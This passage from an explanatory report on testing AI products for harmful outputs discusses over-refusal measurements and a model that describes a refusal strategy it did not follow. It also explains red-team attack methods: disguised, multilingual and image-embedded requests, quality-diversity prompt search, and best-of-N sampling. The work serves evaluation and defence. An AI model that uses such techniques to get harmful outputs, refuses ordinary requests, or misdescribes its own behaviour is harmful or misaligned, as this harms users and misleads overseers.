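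| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | Better on all three, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones | Higher on all three |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the training method, because GPT-5's larger gains may partly come from its greater capability. That pair did show one decline, a small fall in safety on malicious prompts about illicit activity. The researchers think the additional failures were probably mild.

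The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts may come from adding suggestions to refusals rather than doing more of what users asked. On the 1-to-4 scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so adding a suggestion to each refusal can raise a model's score by a point or two. The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe responses, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of responses.

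As a partly independent check, human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people reviewed the responses to each prompt. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, against 85% of o3's.

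The team also graded severity on four levels, which combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These shares can mislead on their own, because a model with 10 severe failures out of 20 would look better if it added 20 trivial ones, which would lower the severe share from 50% to 25%. For the main set of prompts, the paper also gives severity as a share of all responses, and this measure still shows a shift towards milder harm.

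In all of this, OpenAI was evaluating its own models under its own policy. The prompts came from real users, a clear advantage over AdvBench, but the team sampled from safety-related topics. The sample would probably have missed a question about unwinding after work, no matter how harmful the answer was.

### Are high-level answers safe?

Safe-completion training assumes that a general answer to a risky question does less harm than a detailed one. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, matched as closely as possible in subject, complexity and level of detail. Each set also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts.

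Because each task has three matched versions, testers can check whether a model is safe on all three. Suppose a model gives 6 unsafe responses to 30 prompts, three for each of 10 tasks. Its average safety is 80%. If the failures all fall on two tasks, the model is fully safe on eight of the ten, but if they fall on six different tasks, it is fully safe on only four. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions of more tasks.

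The researchers then sorted responses to the dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

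High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. The models weren't told which type of answer to give and may have given high-level ones mainly to the riskiest prompts, so this doesn't prove that removing detail is useless. It does show that a judge shouldn't pass a response just because it has no numbered steps. An explanation of why a safeguard fails can help an attacker even if it includes no procedure, and models did worse on explanation and troubleshooting tasks than on planning ones. GPT-5's offer of a supplier checklist in the pyrotechnics example belongs in the middle row of the table.

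Small changes in wording affected safety here too. On average, models gave safe responses to every paraphrase in 53% of the sets, unsafe responses to every paraphrase in 21%, and a mix of the two in 25%.

Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what the right strategy would be for the dual-use prompts that had drawn unsafe responses. GPT-5.4 often answered that it should limit its response or refuse, although it had done neither. A tester therefore learns little about how a product behaves by asking it to explain the policy.

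The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped filter them and graded the responses, and both were among the models tested. The grader tended to rate harm on dual-use prompts as milder than four student annotators did, so the percentages of unsafe responses may be too low.

### When the harm depends on who asks

Some critics of a response-based policy would object that the same response can be harmless when given to one person and dangerous when given to another. A judge who reads only the response cannot tell these cases apart. OpenAI's policy handles the clearest cases by keeping a rule that the model should refuse users who say they intend to do harm, even when it would give the same information to someone else.

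The *Model Spec* illustrates this with the volume of a sphere. If a user wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse. It should give the formula and a short caution to a user who simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The refusal prevents very little, since the formula is in any geometry textbook, but OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

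Context can also show that a user is at risk. In another example, someone who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. A list of shops would be fine for most users, but here OpenAI treats it as a violation because it ignores a possible sign that the user is suicidal. The judge has to see the request to apply either rule, even though it is judging the response.

A rule about stated intent does not stop users who lie. For the most dangerous information, the policy withholds operational detail from everyone, so lying does not help. For less dangerous information, some people with bad intentions will get answers that would be harmless if given to others, and preventing this would mean refusing many honest users.

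### Scoring the request and the response separately

Intent can also enter the severity rating. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method Scale AI uses in cybersecurity. Graders score how harmful the request is before they read the response, because the response can make the same prompt look innocent or malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user given working code only has to find a target.

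The two scores together set the severity. If a product writes a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Keeping the scores separate is good practice, even though the post recommending it is partly an advertisement for Scale, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and other clients. The spam policy in OpenAI's guide similarly uses one label for what a text contains and another for what the user asked for.

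OpenAI's evaluation reported results by intent class but graded the severity of harm on the same scale for every class. This is easier to apply to a product for the general public, where the user may be the person who gets hurt. Scale's method treats a failure as less serious when the request was innocent, which makes sense if the concern is helping attackers. But if Bullwinkel and colleagues are right that unprovoked harm is worse, the drink-driving answer should count as more serious because the request was innocent. An output policy can handle both cases by stating, for each category, whether an innocent request makes a violation more or less severe.

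### Harmless pieces and harmful wholes

A policy applied to one response at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that answers to separate, harmless-looking questions can together help more with misuse than the answer to a direct request, and that this effect is larger in biology than in cybersecurity. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes measuring how much a user learns about a forbidden subject from a set of responses, whether or not each response is permissible alone.

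Judging whole conversations, as Oathout and colleagues do, is part of the remedy. Three partial answers that add up to a working tool then count as providing the tool. This approach doesn't help when the pieces come from separate conversations or accounts, because no single transcript contains them all. The company can list the combined result as a harm in its policy, but it would need to monitor use across conversations to detect it.

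### Counting unnecessary refusals

If testers score only safety, a product can get the top score by refusing everything. Röttger and colleagues say such a model would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", and they designed the XSTest suite to detect such models. Most of the suite's safe prompts are paired with an unsafe one that differs by a few words. For example, a question about killing a Python process is paired with one about killing a person.

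The early results show why a suite needs both safe and unsafe prompts. In 2023, an unguarded Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with the most unsafe ones. Adding a system prompt with safety instructions reduced its unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full refusals of safe prompts by more than half, to 14%.

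The problem persists in newer models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, in matched sets of three that differ in the protein's biological risk. The share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models given the same prompts.

A refusal rate alone cannot show which of these models was better calibrated. The team therefore also used Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on the riskier prompts minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the riskier prompts. A high J does not prove good judgement, though, because the riskier prompts also described legitimate research and refusal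 may not have been the right response to them.

Half of the 18 frontier models also tended to hedge and then help with the riskier prompts. A judge who records only "refused" or "answered" would miss this, which is another reason to rate helpfulness on a scale, as Yuan and colleagues did.

For some products, the output policy should list refusal as a harm. Suppose a parent tells the hospital's assistant that a toddler has swallowed some sleeping pills and asks how many are dangerous. Someone planning an overdose might use many of the same words, so a product trained to refuse such messages might also refuse the parent, who needs to hear at once that this is an emergency and whom to call. A bare refusal would score 1 for safety on most scales, but the hospital should count it as a high-severity failure.

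## Searching for requests the designers did not expect

An output policy can forbid a bare refusal to the parent of a poisoned toddler, but testers still have to find the requests that produce one. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise starting from each forbidden response and working back to the requests that might lead to it. They narrow the search by asking what the product can do and where people will use it. For example, large models can often read encoded text that small ones cannot, so trying encoded requests on a small model would probably waste time.

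In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend starting before the product is built. They want everyone involved to state both what the system is for and what it must never do, because this often reveals assumptions that nobody had noticed.

### Working back from a response

A harmful answer is often a normal, helpful answer given to the wrong person or in the wrong circumstances. Testers can therefore ask what fact would make a normal answer dangerous, who would be in that situation, and how that person would put the question. For the hospital's assistant, the results might look like this invented example:

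| Forbidden response | What makes a normal answer dangerous | Who might ask | Form of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult dose for a small child | The child's age came up several messages earlier | A tired parent | Several turns |
| Reassurance about an urgent symptom | The user plays the symptom down or uses a local word for it | An older patient | Indirect wording or dialect |
| Two medicines that should not be combined | One of them has a foreign brand name | A visitor from abroad | Another language |
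| A dangerous dose presented as fact | The user wants realistic detail for a story | A hobby novelist | Fiction |

None of these people wants to hurt anyone, and a list of harmful-looking requests would probably include none of their questions.

### Forms of request

A model can often give the same harmful response to several forms of request. Researchers usually list these forms as attack techniques, but innocent people use all of them too.

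| Form | What changes | An innocent reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect wording | Slang, jargon, misspellings, hints or hypothetical cases | The user is embarrassed, or is a specialist |
| Other languages and dialects | The language, or a mixture of languages | The user speaks that way |
| Fiction and role play | The content is part of a story or a character's speech | The user is writing or playing a game |
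| Several turns | The meaning depends on earlier messages | Most long conversations work like this |
| Images and files | Some of the request is outside the typed text | The user uploads a photo of a label |
| Ordinary questions | Nothing in the request suggests harm | The user simply wants to know |

Simple attacks are worth trying first, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's internal workings, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the instructions were in the image.

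They found fewer surprises when they tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English. The models had received their later training, including safety training, only in English, yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over well to the other three languages. All three are widely written, so this result is weak evidence about languages with less text to learn from. Testers may also need to redefine a harm for another country instead of translating the prompts.

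Ordinary prompts can produce harm that is visible only across many responses. The Microsoft team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people shown. If all 50 pictures of a secretary showed a woman, they would reveal a stereotype, even though no single picture would break a sensible rule.

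### Whom to recruit

The best testers for a product include people who understand the harm and people who will use the product. Microsoft's team brings in experts in medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons, where neither its own staff nor a language model can reliably assess a response. For conversations with distressed users, such as someone who has lost a relative, it works with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Their draft guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and list possible harms to the user by severity.

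Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teams are too technical. They say red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, and AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in finished models. They would add lawyers, ethicists, managers and people from the communities a product affects. They also cite research suggesting that most employees who do this work know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics.

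The paper bases this argument on military and cybersecurity practice and doesn't test whether mixed teams find more failures. Such evidence may be hard to get, since none of the 22 practitioners in the interviews described earlier had worked with outside experts on red-teaming. Still, a team of engineers seems unlikely to think of the local word for a symptom. The hospital could start with a pharmacist, an emergency nurse, a few patients and carers who speak different languages, and one security specialist. All of them may have to read disturbing material, so they need to be able to stop and get support.

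### How much the instructions matter

Recruits then need a brief, the instructions that tell them what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier pieces of work, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated methods. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions:

| Dimension | Range in practice |
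|---|---|
| Specificity | Any bad behaviour, to one named risk |
| Length | One line, to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, to complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, to detailed criteria for each category |
| Expertise | No requirement, to licensed professionals |
| Target | A chat window, to a system that can take actions |
| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions, to orders to ignore ethics |
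| Roles | One person does everything, to separate attackers and judges |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no label afterwards, to a score that guides the next attempt |
| Reporting format | Free text, to a fixed template |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes, to two weeks |
| Timing | Everyone together, to people working alone |
| Incentives | Pay or prizes, to appeals to help AI safety |

Two teams could therefore test the same product for the same harm using briefs that have almost nothing in common. To measure the effect, the researchers took five real briefs, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each brief for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and to mental health) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least specific version named only "physical harm", the middle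 version named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making a particular poison.

This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 red-teaming prompts from each set. Its first drafts did not work, so the team used PAIR, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's responses. They sent the resulting prompts to five models with public weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses were unusable, which left 20,812 to score. A judge model rated each from 1 to 10, and the team counted a score of 6 or more as a successful attack.

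| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: without / with | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Definitions of harm: without / with | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The effect of specificity differed between kinds of harm, which the averages hide. More detail lowered the attack success rate for autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%) and for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%). For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% at the highest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific target helps an attack unless the target is too narrow or the model is heavily defended against it. GLM-5.2, one of the better-defended models, failed on 13.9% of the vague attacks about physical harm but only about 5% of the more specific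 ones.

The evidence on specificity is the strongest because the researchers controlled it. They did not vary examples and definitions independently. Each of the five original briefs either had them or did not, so the comparison is between a few briefs that also differ in other ways. The comparison by length has a similar problem. Once the team adjusted for the target, the kind of harm and the original brief, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of the order in the table.

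The effects are also modest. The four features together explain about 6% of the variation in the results, and adding the kind of harm, original brief and target model raises this to about 10%. Switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to another target model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The same patterns appeared when the team used a leading commercial model as attacker and then as target.

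The simulation involved no people, so some of its results may not apply to human testers. For example, the researchers think formal definitions may have lowered success by triggering safety refusals, which would not happen with a nurse. The hospital still needs its definitions to judge responses, whether or not its testers see them. Examples may raise success by giving the attacker something to imitate, but imitation is a poor way to find unexpected requests.

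A sensible compromise is to run some sessions with an open brief and no examples, then others that each focus on one policy category. Evaluators should publish both kinds of brief or, if that is unsafe, describe them along the thirteen dimensions. If a team finds few harms of some kind, its instructions may be part of the reason.

The simulation did not vary how long red-teaming lasted. An earlier review found that testers short of time kept returning to the easiest harms, so reserving time for each category helps. A team can then continue as long as its sessions produce new kinds of harmful responses.

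### Success rates and coverage

Counting the kinds of harmful response matters because a team can raise its success rate by getting the same kind again and again. Suppose two teams each send 100 requests. Team A gets 60 harmful responses, but 54 of them give the same bad advice about driving after drinking, and the other six are split evenly between two other kinds. Team B gets 15 harmful responses, three each of five kinds. Team B has found five kinds of harmful response to Team A's three, even though its success rate is a quarter as high.

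Automated attackers are especially prone to repeating the same kinds of request. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, so an attacker that finds an attack that works tends to keep using it. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared existing methods and found that the more successful ones covered fewer topics. Against GPT-4o, one attacker wrote mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins.

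### Searching with a grid

One remedy is to make variety part of the goal. *Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of solutions that differ from one another, each of them the best of its kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to red-teaming in 2024. Their method has six steps:

1. The testers choose ten types of harm and ten styles of request, which make a grid of 100 cells. Each cell can hold one prompt.
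2. A language model writes the first prompts.
3. The program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell as its destination. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
4. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the new harm type, then rewrites it again to fit the new style. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
5. The program sends the new prompt to the target model. A judge model compares the response with the one produced by the destination cell's current prompt, and decides which is more harmful.
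6. The winning prompt stays in the cell, and the program returns to step 3.

Here is a small invented grid for the hospital. The numbers are a judge's estimates, from 0 to 1, that the response to the stored prompt is harmful. (Rainbow Teaming's judge only picks the worse of two responses, but scores make the example easier to follow.)

| | Ordinary question | Fiction | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
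| Unsafe dose | 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |
| False reassurance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Another patient's details | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The next three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Prompt to rewrite | Destination | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe dose, fiction | False reassurance, several turns | 0.8 | Replaces the prompt that scored 0.3 |
| 2 | False reassurance, several turns | Unsafe dose, several turns | 0.5 | Fills the empty cell |
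| 3 | False reassurance, ordinary question | Unsafe dose, ordinary question | 0.1 | Discarded, since the current prompt scores 0.2 |

Round 2 builds on the prompt from round 1. This is the method's main advantage, because a trick that works for one harm often works for another after small changes. When Samvelyan and colleagues had the program write every prompt from scratch, the program was less successful.

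After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts produced unsafe responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% produced them from two other small models. These percentages cover only the prompts the search kept, so they are closer to the share of cells where it found a failure than to an ordinary attack success rate.

The wording check in step 4 made the prompts more varied but lowered their success rate. The researchers measured shared wording with Self-BLEU, where a higher score means more repetition. With the check, the success rate was 92% and Self-BLEU was 0.42. Without it, the success rate rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose to 0.79 because the program put near-copies of the best prompts in many cells.

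They also tried to fix the failures by training Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found. Its failure rate on 300 other prompts found by the same method fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still ended with a 39% attack success rate. A company that tested its fix only on the old kind of prompt would have thought the problem was almost gone.

### More prompts, trained attackers and more topics

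*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold instead of one per grid cell. Its judge scores each response separately, so the program can test many rewrites at once. Against the model Ministral 8B, it produced 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

The larger number is weak evidence of greater variety. Both methods scored about 0.84 for varied wording, but the researchers calculated RainbowPlus's score using only the top-scoring prompt from each cell. RainbowPlus's success rate on one dataset, 95.55% against 54.36% for the other method, is also based only on those prompts. With all its prompts included, its success rate was 87.39%.

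RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% across twelve models on the 400 requests in HarmBench. Ten of these were older open models. The rate was much lower for the other two, at 29.0% for GPT-4o Mini and 6.0% for GPT-4.1 Nano.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, known as QDRT, train four attacker models and give each one different styles to specialise in. Their grid has 14 harm types and 11 styles, or 154 cells. An attacker earns a reward equal to

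P(right harm type) × P(right style) × P(unsafe response)

averaged over the target's responses. Multiplying the three means that an attacker gains little from a harmful response of the wrong type. A judge model assigns the harm type after reading both the prompt and the response, whereas Rainbow Teaming assumes that a prompt belongs in the cell the program aimed at.

Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of cells that contain at least one prompt, and the QD-Score as the sum of the harm scores in all the cells. In the small hospital grid, three rounds raised coverage from eight of the nine cells to all nine, and the QD-Score from 2.2 to 3.2, but only three cells scored above 0.5. Full coverage does not mean that the search found a harmful response of every type, so the last column below divides the QD-Score by the number of cells.

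| Target model | Coverage, Rainbow Teaming | Coverage, GFlowNets (an earlier trained attacker) | Coverage, QDRT | Average harm score per cell, QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 74% | 96% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 75% | 98% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 80% | 98% | 0.85 |

Rainbow Teaming's low coverage here may partly reflect the stricter way of assigning prompts to cells. If so, the prompts in its own grids were less varied than their labels.

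RedTopic starts from a harmless prompt instead of a grid. The prompt provides a realistic setting, and an attacker model adds a harmful aim. The attacker's reward depends on how harmful the response is, how well it fits the setting, and variety in words, sentences and topics. In an example comparison of attacks on GPT-4o, an earlier attacker called CALM nearly matched RedTopic on varied wording (0.209 against 0.219) but scored much lower on varied topics (0.011 against 0.139).

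### Letting results choose the next test

Another approach is to test more heavily where the product has already failed. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which one model writes a test, the target responds, a third model judges the response, and the result influences the next test. The system tries each of 12 risk categories once, then chooses categories mostly by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing effort between options that look promising and options that are still uncertain.

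For a category with n tests and f failures, the program draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose that category A has failed 4 tests out of 6, B has failed none out of 1, and C has failed none out of 12. The distributions for A, B and C have averages of 0.63, 0.33 and 0.07. B still beats A in one draw out of six, because a single safe result proves little. C beats A about once in 740 draws, so the program has nearly given up on it.

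To prevent repeated copies of one successful test, the system shows the test writer summaries of the 12 latest and five highest-scoring tests. The writer must then change something, such as the language, the format or the supposed user.

In one experiment, seven models took turns as test writer and judge, and the target was always Kimi K2.6. A fixed set of prompts produced failure rates of 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge, while the 49 adaptive runs produced rates of 8.1% to 77%. The choice of test writer explained 73.9% of the variation between runs, and the choice of judge explained 5.6%. With GPT-5.5 as the test writer, the failure rate averaged 57.8%, more than twice the average with any other writer.

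These rates measure how often the search found failures, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading them as the chance of failure in real use. They also include failures such as false claims and unnecessary refusals. When the search started from well-known lists of harmful requests, these failures were among the most common, and direct jailbreaks were among the least common.

Adaptive search can also become narrow. In one run of 99 tests, the initial round of 12 found no weakness, and the next test found one. Of the 87 tests after the initial round, 58 went to two categories. This focus suits a developer who wants to understand a known weakness, but an evaluator interested in coverage should set a minimum number of tests for every category.

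In the runs with GPT-5.5 as test writer, the average failure rate rose only from 57.73% after 225 tests to 57.83% after 285. A steady rate like this is not a good reason to stop testing either, because the rate would also level off if the search kept finding the same few problems.

### Who chose the grid?

Most of these searches can find unexpected requests only within categories that the designers chose. RedTopic is the exception, since its attacker can find its own topics. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that someone must define the grid by hand, which makes it hard to find new types of harm. Wang and colleagues do not establish how much their results would change with a different list of styles.

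Of the 11 styles in their list, ten are ways to disguise a harmful request or to pressure or confuse the model, and the eleventh is to state the harmful request plainly. The grid has no cell for an innocent question, such as one about unwinding after work, so a search could fill all 154 cells without trying one.

The simplest improvement is to add ordinary questions as a style, as in the hospital grid. Evaluators can also add a row for harmful responses that fit none of the listed types, and have the judge choose the row by reading the response. If that row begins to collect many responses, the policy needs a new category. Some searches should also start from real user messages, much as RedTopic starts from harmless prompts, but they should not add a harmful aim as RedTopic does.

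Adding rows and columns quickly increases the number of cells to test. Twelve harm types and six forms of request make 72 cells, and testing each in four languages makes 288. Evaluators will have to leave some combinations out, and should list the omissions in the results.

### Measuring variety among responses

Even a well-chosen grid mainly measures variety among requests. A slang question, a scene from a play and a message in Spanish would fill three cells even if the product answered all three with the same paragraph of bad advice. The three cells would then record a single problem in the product, perhaps with a single fix.

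RedTopic's measure of topic variety can be adapted to check for this. A safety classifier converts each prompt and its response together into a vector, e. The variety score for item i is

D_i = 1 − (average cosine similarity between e_i and its k nearest neighbours)

where a cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Averaging D_i over all the items gives the score for the set. To keep requests and responses apart, evaluators can calculate one score from the prompts alone and another from the responses that the judge has confirmed as harmful.

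The choice of classifier affects the result. Ding and colleagues tested theirs, LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, on sets of prompts with known topics. Prompts with one template and many topics scored 0.109 to 0.152, and prompts with many templates and one topic scored 0.026 to 0.053. LLaMA-Guard-3-1B therefore separated the two groups well, but a second classifier gave overlapping scores, 0.112 to 0.147 for the first group and 0.099 to 0.166 for the second. Evaluators should run the same kind of check on responses before trusting a classifier's scores.

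People can also sort the harmful responses into groups according to the damage that would follow. If p_g is the share of responses in group g, the effective number of kinds is

1 / Σ p_g²

Ecologists use the same formula to measure the variety of species. Team A's 60 harmful responses, in groups of 54, 3 and 3, give an effective number of 1.2. Team B's 15 responses, in five equal groups, give 5. The number of groups is also worth reporting, because the formula gives little weight to rare kinds, and a rare kind may be the most serious.

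Varied prompts that draw similar responses suggest one weakness that users can reach in many ways. Nearly identical prompts can also draw quite different harmful responses. The difference may come from small changes in wording or from chance, and testers can find out which by sending exactly the same prompt many times.

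## Sampling many responses to the same request

Suppose testers send the hospital's assistant the question about the toddler and the sleeping pills, and it rightly tells the parent to call emergency services at once. One safe response does not show that the assistant will always answer this request safely, because it may answer the next parent differently.

### The chance of seeing a rare response

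Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term *elicitation probability* for the chance that one sampled response to a given request shows a given behaviour. If a request has an elicitation probability p for harmful responses, each response is safe with probability 1 − p. The chance that N independent responses are all safe is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one harmful response is

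1 − (1 − p)^N

| Responses sampled | p = 0.02 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 86% | 18% |

If a problem appears in 0.2% of responses to a request, a tester who samples 100 responses will miss it about four times out of five. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 1,500 responses. The probability of at least one bad response is calculated the same way whether one attacker tries 1,000 times or 1,000 worried parents each ask once.

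The samples have to be independent draws from the product as people use it. Each one needs a new conversation with no memory of the others, and a cached response doesn't count as a new sample. Testers should keep the product's temperature setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

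### How often repeated sampling finds harm

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a sense of how much an evaluation can miss when it checks only one response per request. The researchers sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. They first took one response per request, always choosing the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 responses per request at a temperature of 1.

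| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many responses per request, even a very accurate judge can raise false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only safe responses would be counted as failures. The false-alarm rate on Olmo 3 was probably below 1 in 50,000, since a higher rate alone would have pushed its figure above 17.9%. False alarms could therefore explain much of Olmo 3's figure, but they can't explain 64% or 74% unless the judge made far more mistakes on the other models.

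Hajra and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 prompts from each of four suites, all made up of openly harmful requests. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response rose with the number of samples on every suite:

| Suite | 16 responses | 64 responses | 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 49% | 75% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 63% | 87% | 99% |
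| HarmBench | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 82% | 95% | 100% |

Raising the temperature or letting the decoder choose from more of the unlikely tokens made the responses more varied, which also increased the share with the number of responses kept at 64. Harmful responses found at a raised temperature show that the model can produce them, but not how often the product would do so at its normal setting.

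These results also show that the formula above applies to one request, not to a whole suite. If every AdvBench prompt had the same elicitation probability, a 49% rate after 16 responses would imply 93% after 64. The actual rate was 75%, because some prompts fail easily and others almost never do.

Researchers have used this spread to predict the results of many attempts from a few. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the elicitation probabilities in a suite. The paper compares the resulting predictions with records of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, coding and AdvBench. They were more accurate than those from the common method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates, which sometimes predicted rates above 100%.

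Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, reduce the calculation to a short formula. If n is the number of attempts already made on each request and N is a larger number, then

share still safe after N = (share still safe after n) × (n / N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have tiny elicitation probabilities. Suppose that 40% of requests are still safe after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts about 16% would be safe, so the attack success rate would rise from 60% to 84%. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. The value of α belongs to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and testers have to fit it again if any of these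 changes. (Because rates grow at different speeds, the better of two attacks after one attempt may be the worse after 15.)

### Searching for varied responses

Most of 1,024 responses to a harmful request will be refusals that say nearly the same thing. Hajra and colleagues reduce this waste by generating many short openings and finishing only a varied selection of them. To get 64 full responses, their method works like this:

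1. The model writes 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each.
2. A program keeps 256 of them, choosing a set that is fluent and varied in meaning.
3. The model adds 64 tokens to each, and the program keeps 64 in the same way.
4. The model finishes those 64.

The program measures fluency by how likely the model was to write the text, and variety by the average distance between vectors that represent the openings. Hajra and colleagues chose not to use a safety judge in the selection because the search would miss whatever the judge misses.

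For 512-token responses, the model writes about 106,000 tokens in total, roughly 20% of the 524,000 needed for 1,024 full responses. The measured running time was between 8% and 29% of that for plain sampling, depending on the model and response length. In all 16 combinations of four models and four suites, the 64 responses included a harmful one for at least 97% as many prompts as the 1,024 did. On average, 96% of prompts produced a harmful response this way, compared with 70% for 64 plain samples.

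The method works only if harmful responses differ in meaning from refusals. They did for most of the prompts the researchers plotted, but a harmful answer to an ordinary question may differ from a safe one by a single number, such as a dose. Variety in meaning would be a poor way to find such errors.

The finds can also help developers repair a model. Hajra and colleagues trained copies of one model to prefer refusals to the harmful responses that each search method had found. They then tested every copy with 64 plain samples per prompt:

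| Source of the harmful responses used in training | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search, an older way to force variety | 41% |
| Plain sampling | 36% |
| Expanding and pruning | 24% |

This suggests that a wider range of bad examples improves training, although about a quarter of the prompts still produced a harmful response. The attack success rate doesn't measure whether the retrained models also refused harmless requests more often.

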